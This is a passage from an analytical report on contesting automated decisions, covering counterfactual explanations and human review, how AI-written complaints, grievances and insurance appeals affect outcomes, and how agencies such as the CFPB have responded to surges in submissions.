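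The two sides disagree mainly about whether to rely on human review before anyone has shown that it works, and less about what good review requires. Kaminski and Urban do not want individual appeals to replace audits and other controls on the whole system. Green's argument is strongest against laws that require only a reviewer's presence. It is weaker against a rule like California's, which requires the reviewer to have authority and consider new evidence, although a firm could still formally comply while upholding every decision. A regulator could test for this by sending the firm's reviewers a sample of cases with known errors and counting how many they correct.

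### Would a higher income have changed the answer?

People also need grounds for an appeal. Companies can easily provide these by giving a counterfactual explanation. This describes a change in the facts that would have changed the decision, such as "with an income $5,000 higher, you would have got the loan". Software can find such a change by altering the application slightly until the decision changes, so nobody needs to understand how the model works.

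In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) argue that counterfactual explanations are much better at helping people get a different decision next time than at helping them overturn the last one. They call the first purpose recourse and the second contestability, which they define as having information that someone can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. The information need not prove an error, but it must show a serious enough possibility of one to justify a review. This definition is narrower than one based on the practical chance of getting a decision changed, which also depends on the reviewer's powers.

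Recourse and contestation usually need different facts. Telling a rejected job applicant "with one more internship, you would have got an interview" gives them something to act on, but no reason to think the rejection was wrong. "If you were white, you would have got an interview" is strong evidence of discrimination, though it doesn't show the applicant how to improve their chances. Both statements can be true of the same application, and an employer allowed to choose which one to provide will prefer the first.

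Giving people every relevant explanation quickly becomes impractical as the number of characteristics grows. A model might reject a black woman and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. Checking two characteristics therefore takes three tests, one for each alone and one for both together. Checking *n* characteristics that each have one alternative takes 2ⁿ − 1 tests, which is 31 for five characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

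A counterfactual explanation can also help someone show that a generally accurate model is wrong about them. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan whom a model rates as likely to develop chronic fatigue. He learns that the rating would have been different if he ate meat. Linking diet to fatigue makes sense for most vegans, who tend to get less iron, but he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that often leaves people with too much iron. The explanation gives him a good argument against the rating, but only if he knows enough medicine to recognise it.

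The customer whose bankruptcy followed a dispute over medical insurance could use an explanation in the same way. If the bank says it would have approved the loan without the bankruptcy, the customer can reply that this bankruptcy is poor evidence of how they handle money.

Counterfactual explanations are a poor way to find mistakes in the data. Suppose a bank has recorded a customer's debts incorrectly, but tells her only that she would have got the mortgage with a larger deposit. She has no reason to suspect an error. Huang and Grote suggest that the bank should show customers the data it holds and ask them to confirm it. They say this guarantees that any error will be found, which is too optimistic, because people overlook mistakes and correct data can still go into a wrong formula. But the check takes little effort, and the GDPR already entitles people to see and correct their data.

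Huang and Grote propose letting people test their own suspicions by asking the model questions. A driver accused of fraud might ask what would have happened without three cancelled trips, and then without a detour. The company would have to limit the number of questions, because enough answers could let someone copy the model, learn private information or work out how to commit fraud undetected. Since most people would not know what to ask, Huang and Grote also suggest giving them case workers with legal and statistical knowledge.

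Their analysis assumes a fully automated decision. When an employee takes part, the person affected needs to know how the employee used the software's answer, which no test of the model can reveal. Even if Uber had told the drivers which trips triggered the fraud alert, they would not have learned whether anyone in Kraków had looked at those trips.

Case workers would be expensive, and the proposal does not specify who should pay for them. The Uber and Ola drivers had a union and specialist lawyers to do this work, and three of the four dismissed drivers still needed an appeal court to establish that Uber owed them an explanation.

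## Complaints and appeals written with AI

Few people who dispute a decision have a lawyer or case worker, but many can now use a chatbot to write the letter in a minute, often for free. The best evidence of how this changes outcomes comes from complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US agency that oversees banks, lenders and credit-reporting companies.

The CFPB forwards most complaints to the company concerned, which normally has 15 days to respond. The company may pay money, offer another remedy such as correcting a credit record, or just explain its decision. The CFPB publishes the text of many complaints along with the type of response, so researchers can look for signs of AI use and compare the responses to complaints with and without them.

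### How many complaints involve AI

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The widespread adoption of large language model-assisted writing across society*, studied 687,241 complaints from January 2022 to August 2024. They estimated the overall share of AI-assisted text without trying to identify individual AI-written complaints. For example, suppose a word appears twice per 1,000 words in complaints from before ChatGPT and 12 times per 1,000 in complaints written by a language model. If it appears four times per 1,000 words in new complaints, about a fifth of that text probably comes from a model, because (4 − 2) ÷ (12 − 2) = 0.2. The researchers made this kind of estimate from all the words at once.

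Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the method wrongly attributed about 1.5% of the text to AI. The estimate rose to 15.3% by August 2023 and 17.7% by August 2024. When Liang and colleagues tested the method on mixtures they had made, it overestimated the AI share by about two percentage points, giving 17.1% when the true share was 15%. But it misses AI text that people have heavily edited, so the real share could be higher.

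Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, used a commercial detector that scores each complaint separately. They counted a complaint as AI-written only if the detector gave at least a 99% probability that AI wrote it. By this strict standard, the share rose from almost nothing to 9.8% in March 2024. Both estimates are more than two years old, and newer models are probably harder to detect.

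### Whether AI helps people get relief

After ChatGPT's release, companies gave some form of relief in 49.3% of the complaints that Shin and colleagues classed as AI-written and in 39.9% of those they classed as human-written.

This gap could exist even if AI made no difference. Careful people may be more likely both to use AI and to keep the bank statements that prove their case. The gap could also understate AI's effect, if people who write poorly and usually lose have the most reason to use it. The subject of the complaint matters too, because companies correct credit records much more often than they refund bank charges. When the researchers accounted for the subject and the month, the gap shrank to about five percentage points, by a rough conversion of their figures.

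To account for differences between complainants, the researchers used instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether people use AI but have no other effect on the company's response. They chose how many households in the complainant's neighbourhood had internet access and how many residents spoke a language other than English at home. Neither predicted relief before ChatGPT existed, which supports the choice. The researchers estimated that AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points, with a margin of error of two points.

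That margin looks much too narrow. The two neighbourhood features predict AI use so weakly that, by a rough calculation, a conventional version of the method would have given a margin of tens of percentage points. Most of the apparent precision must come from assumptions about the mathematical form of the relationship. The finding that people who used AI would otherwise have been less likely to get relief must also depend mostly on those assumptions.

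The experiments are more convincing, because the researchers controlled who saw which version of a complaint. They took 20 real complaints and had ChatGPT make three edited versions of each, one clearer, one more coherent and one more professional. In the first experiment, 301 people imagined handling complaints for a company. Each read five complaints and rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to offer money. Edited complaints scored 0.31 points higher than the originals. This effect was fairly large, since in an earlier pilot, complaints that had actually won money scored only 0.55 points higher than those that hadn't.

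A second experiment, with 303 people who had worked in finance, gave almost the same result. In a third, where the edited complaints were no longer than the originals, the effect fell to 0.17 points, so length may have contributed to the earlier results.

Participants didn't pay anyone and, unlike bank employees, couldn't look up the customer's account. The experiments also tested AI only for editing complaints people had already written, which leaves out the risk that a chatbot invents facts or law. But they make it likely that better writing alone can improve a complaint's chances. This helps people whose valid claims were hard to follow, but it also means two customers with the same facts can get different answers. Shin and colleagues suggest that regulators check whether companies treat similar complaints consistently.

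### Grievances and tribunal claims in the UK

Employees in Britain can make a formal complaint to their employer, called a grievance, and take some disputes to an employment tribunal. Moorepay's *The rise of AI‑generated grievances and Tribunal claims* (2026) cites research in which about 60% of UK businesses had received grievances they believed were AI-written, and one in three HR teams had seen AI used in tribunal claims. These figures count employers who have seen at least one example, so they do not show what share of grievances involve AI, and employers may be wrong about which grievances were AI-written.

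Suppose the employee who wants Thursday afternoons off to drive her brother to hospital works in Britain, and her employer refuses her request. A chatbot could tell her that she has a legal right to request flexible working and help her write a clear one-page grievance. It could also produce 30 pages that allege discrimination, cite cases that do not exist and do not mention her request until page 19.

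Employers' lawyers mostly describe the second kind. BTO's *When ChatGPT writes a grievance* repeats a Financial Times report of a 1,000-page grievance that came with a user guide. RIAA Barker Gillette's *Rights and wrongs* warns that AI often misinterprets employment cases and sometimes invents them. Addleshaw Goddard points out that employers still have to consider each point, even when the claims lack merit. A tribunal can increase an employee's compensation by up to 25% if the employer unreasonably failed to follow the grievance code issued by Acas, the public body that tries to settle workplace disputes.

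AI can also harm the employee. According to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Generative AI in the Employment Tribunal*, chatbots encourage some people to overrate their cases and refuse reasonable settlements. The firm also says AI advice has led to many applications for interim relief, an emergency order that tribunals rarely grant, and that tribunal leaders have issued guidance on these applications.

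These law firms sell advice to employers, so they have reason to emphasise the burden. They also rarely hear from employees whose clear letters settled the matter quickly. Their accounts show that bad AI-written grievances exist, but they don't show how often AI improves a grievance.

Tribunals are overloaded. Law Gazette's *The low down* (2026) reports 64,000 open individual claims, a 55% annual rise in individual claims, and hearings listed for 2030. It is unclear how much of this is due to AI. Pinsent Masons' *Acas delays, neurodivergence and AI driving rise in ET claims*, based on claims against 27 of the firm's clients, also attributes the rise to a lack of resources at Acas and more claims linked to neurodivergence. From January 2027, employees will be able to claim unfair dismissal after a shorter time in the job, which will probably bring more claims whether or not people use AI.

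### Appeals against insurance denials

American patients can use AI tools designed for appealing health insurance denials. Counterforce Health, a non-profit in North Carolina, offers one for free. InsuranceNewsNet's *AI vs. AI* explains that the tool analyses the denial letter, searches the patient's policy and medical research, and drafts an appeal. The company Claimable charges $50 for a similar letter.

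Claimable says that 75% of its appeals succeed, according to WABE's *AI-powered tool Claimable helps patients fight insurance claim denials*. CareYaya, a sister company of Counterforce, gives a rate above 70% for an early version of Counterforce's tool. These figures mean little without a comparison group of similar patients with similar denials, because success rates vary widely between types of plan. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* reports that insurers overturned 34% of the denials that patients appealed in these plans, which people buy for themselves. In Medicare Advantage, about 81% of appeals against refused prior authorisation succeed without any special tool.

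AI may help more by getting people to appeal at all. In the plans KFF studied, patients appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 patients with denied claims appeal and 34% win, so three or four get their claims paid. If AI raises the number of appeals to 100 and the success rate drops to 25%, 25 patients win. An insurer could truthfully report that AI had made the average appeal weaker, even though about seven times as many patients had got a wrong or doubtful denial reversed.

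Patients can't easily check these letters. Carmel Shachar of Harvard Law School, quoted in POZ's *AI vs. AI*, says it can be difficult for a layperson to know when AI is hallucinating. A patient may find a letter convincing even though it cites the wrong treatment guideline, and the insurer's doctor may reject it immediately. By then the patient may have lost weeks, and perhaps one of a limited number of appeals.

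### When a long letter stops being a signal

Before AI, a detailed complaint usually meant that someone had cared enough to spend an evening writing it. As in Dukes and Zhu's model of customer service, this effort screened out small claims, but also large claims from people who found complaining too hard.

Suppose 1,000 customers have a complaint against a company. The complaint is worth £200 to 100 of them and £10 to the other 900. Writing a letter takes an evening, which most people value at £50, and 40 of the 100 customers with serious complaints find writing so difficult that they never try. With AI, people value the effort of writing at only £2, and everyone writes. The company can answer 20 letters a day.

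| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Serious complaints received | 60 | 100 |
| Minor complaints received | 0 | 900 |
| Time to answer them all | 3 days | 50 days |

The 40 customers who struggle to write now get an answer. The other 60 still get one, but wait about 25 days on average instead of one or two. Because all the letters are now long and fluent, the company can't tell at a glance which to read first.

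### What organisations have done about it

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases from 11 countries in which officials or other reputable sources blamed AI for a surge in the number or complexity of requests. In one case, German social courts received some submissions of more than 4,000 pages. The researchers do not claim that AI caused each surge, and some surges began before ChatGPT was released. Governments had responded in 56% of the cases, usually with small measures.

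| Response | Documented | Predicted or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting and processing by machine | New AI tools in 21 cases, mostly for a single step, such as analysing comments on British planning proposals | AI that handles routine cases from start to finish |
| Fees | Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests | Fees wherever the law allows them |
| Narrower channels | Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation | Limits per person, appointments in person, closing online channels |
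| Redesigned services | Small changes in 13 cases | Structured forms, digital identity checks, benefits paid without an application |

Schmitz and colleagues expect governments to rely mainly on fees and narrower channels, because these take little time to introduce. They warn that such measures most deter poorer people and those with weak digital skills, and may do nothing about long submissions. For example, a rule of one complaint per person still lets somebody send 1,000 pages.

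Some organisations ask people to keep their complaints short. Brennan (2026) reports in *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* that Ireland's data protection regulator has told people to "submit something short and to the point". Freeths' *The rise of AI-generated workplace disputes* describes British employers changing their grievance policies to make employees accountable for what they submit and, in some cases, to exclude events from long ago. Kingsley Napley (2026) recommends asking the employee to explain in their own words what happened and what they want. In a 15-minute conversation, the employer would probably learn that the employee with the sick brother wants her Thursday afternoons, and could then deal with that first.

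*From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) uses machine learning to predict which CFPB complaints will win money. A company could use such predictions to decide which complaints to read first. But if past staff were more generous to well-written complaints, as the experiments suggest, software trained on their decisions will favour good writing too. Rejecting complaints that seem AI-written would be worse, because it would take writing help away from the people who need it most, and detectors sometimes flag non-native speakers' own writing as AI-written.

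### How the CFPB narrowed its channel

The CFPB received about 1.7 million complaints in 2023, 3.2 million in 2024 and 6.6 million in 2025, of which 88% concerned credit reporting. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) links the increase to language models and AI agents that let "bad actors" flood the system, but gives no estimate of how many complaints involved AI.

AI-written text alone can't explain the growth up to 2024. If 18% of that year's complaints were AI-assisted, and none of those would have been sent without AI, about 2.6 million others would remain, far more than the total for 2023. In a later statement, the CFPB also blamed companies that charge people to repair their credit records, and social media influencers who encourage followers to complain.

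Some complaints were clearly bad. Companies returned about 470,000 in 2025 because they suspected fraud, although one credit-reporting company accounted for more than 90% of these. But the three largest credit-reporting companies said they had given a non-monetary remedy in 2.1 million cases, up from 1.3 million in 2024. Companies define this category differently, so the number is uncertain, but it is hard to reconcile with most complaints being spurious.

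In February 2026 the CFPB added warnings telling people to dispute errors with the credit-reporting companies before complaining to the agency. It has since begun to require a mobile phone number and an email address for an online account, and is considering letting those companies send back complaints from people who did not dispute the error with them first. Cooley's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal* notes that the warnings largely follow a suggestion from an industry group. Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center, quoted by Americans for Financial Reform, argues that the law that created the CFPB does not require people to go to the companies first. In 88% of credit-reporting complaints in 2025, consumers said they had already tried to resolve the problem with the company, though the companies' figures differ.

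A phone check makes it harder for one person to open hundreds of accounts, but it also shuts out some people without a mobile phone, who may be among those AI could help most. AI use in CFPB complaints was slightly higher in areas with less education (19.9% against 17.4%) but much lower outside the most urban areas (10.9% against 18.2%). These are averages for whole areas, so they are only a rough guide to who benefits.

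Longer queues have not yet been documented at the CFPB. It sent 97% of the complaints it forwarded in 2025 to companies within a day, and companies answered more than 99% of those on time. Delays are a greater danger where a person has to read each case, as in a tribunal. Someone who will lose their home next month can't wait behind thousands of less urgent claims. Staff could ask for evidence that a chatbot can't produce without forging it, such as the eviction notice, and read those cases first. Asking only whether a case is urgent wouldn't be enough, because chatbots would soon advise their users to answer yes.
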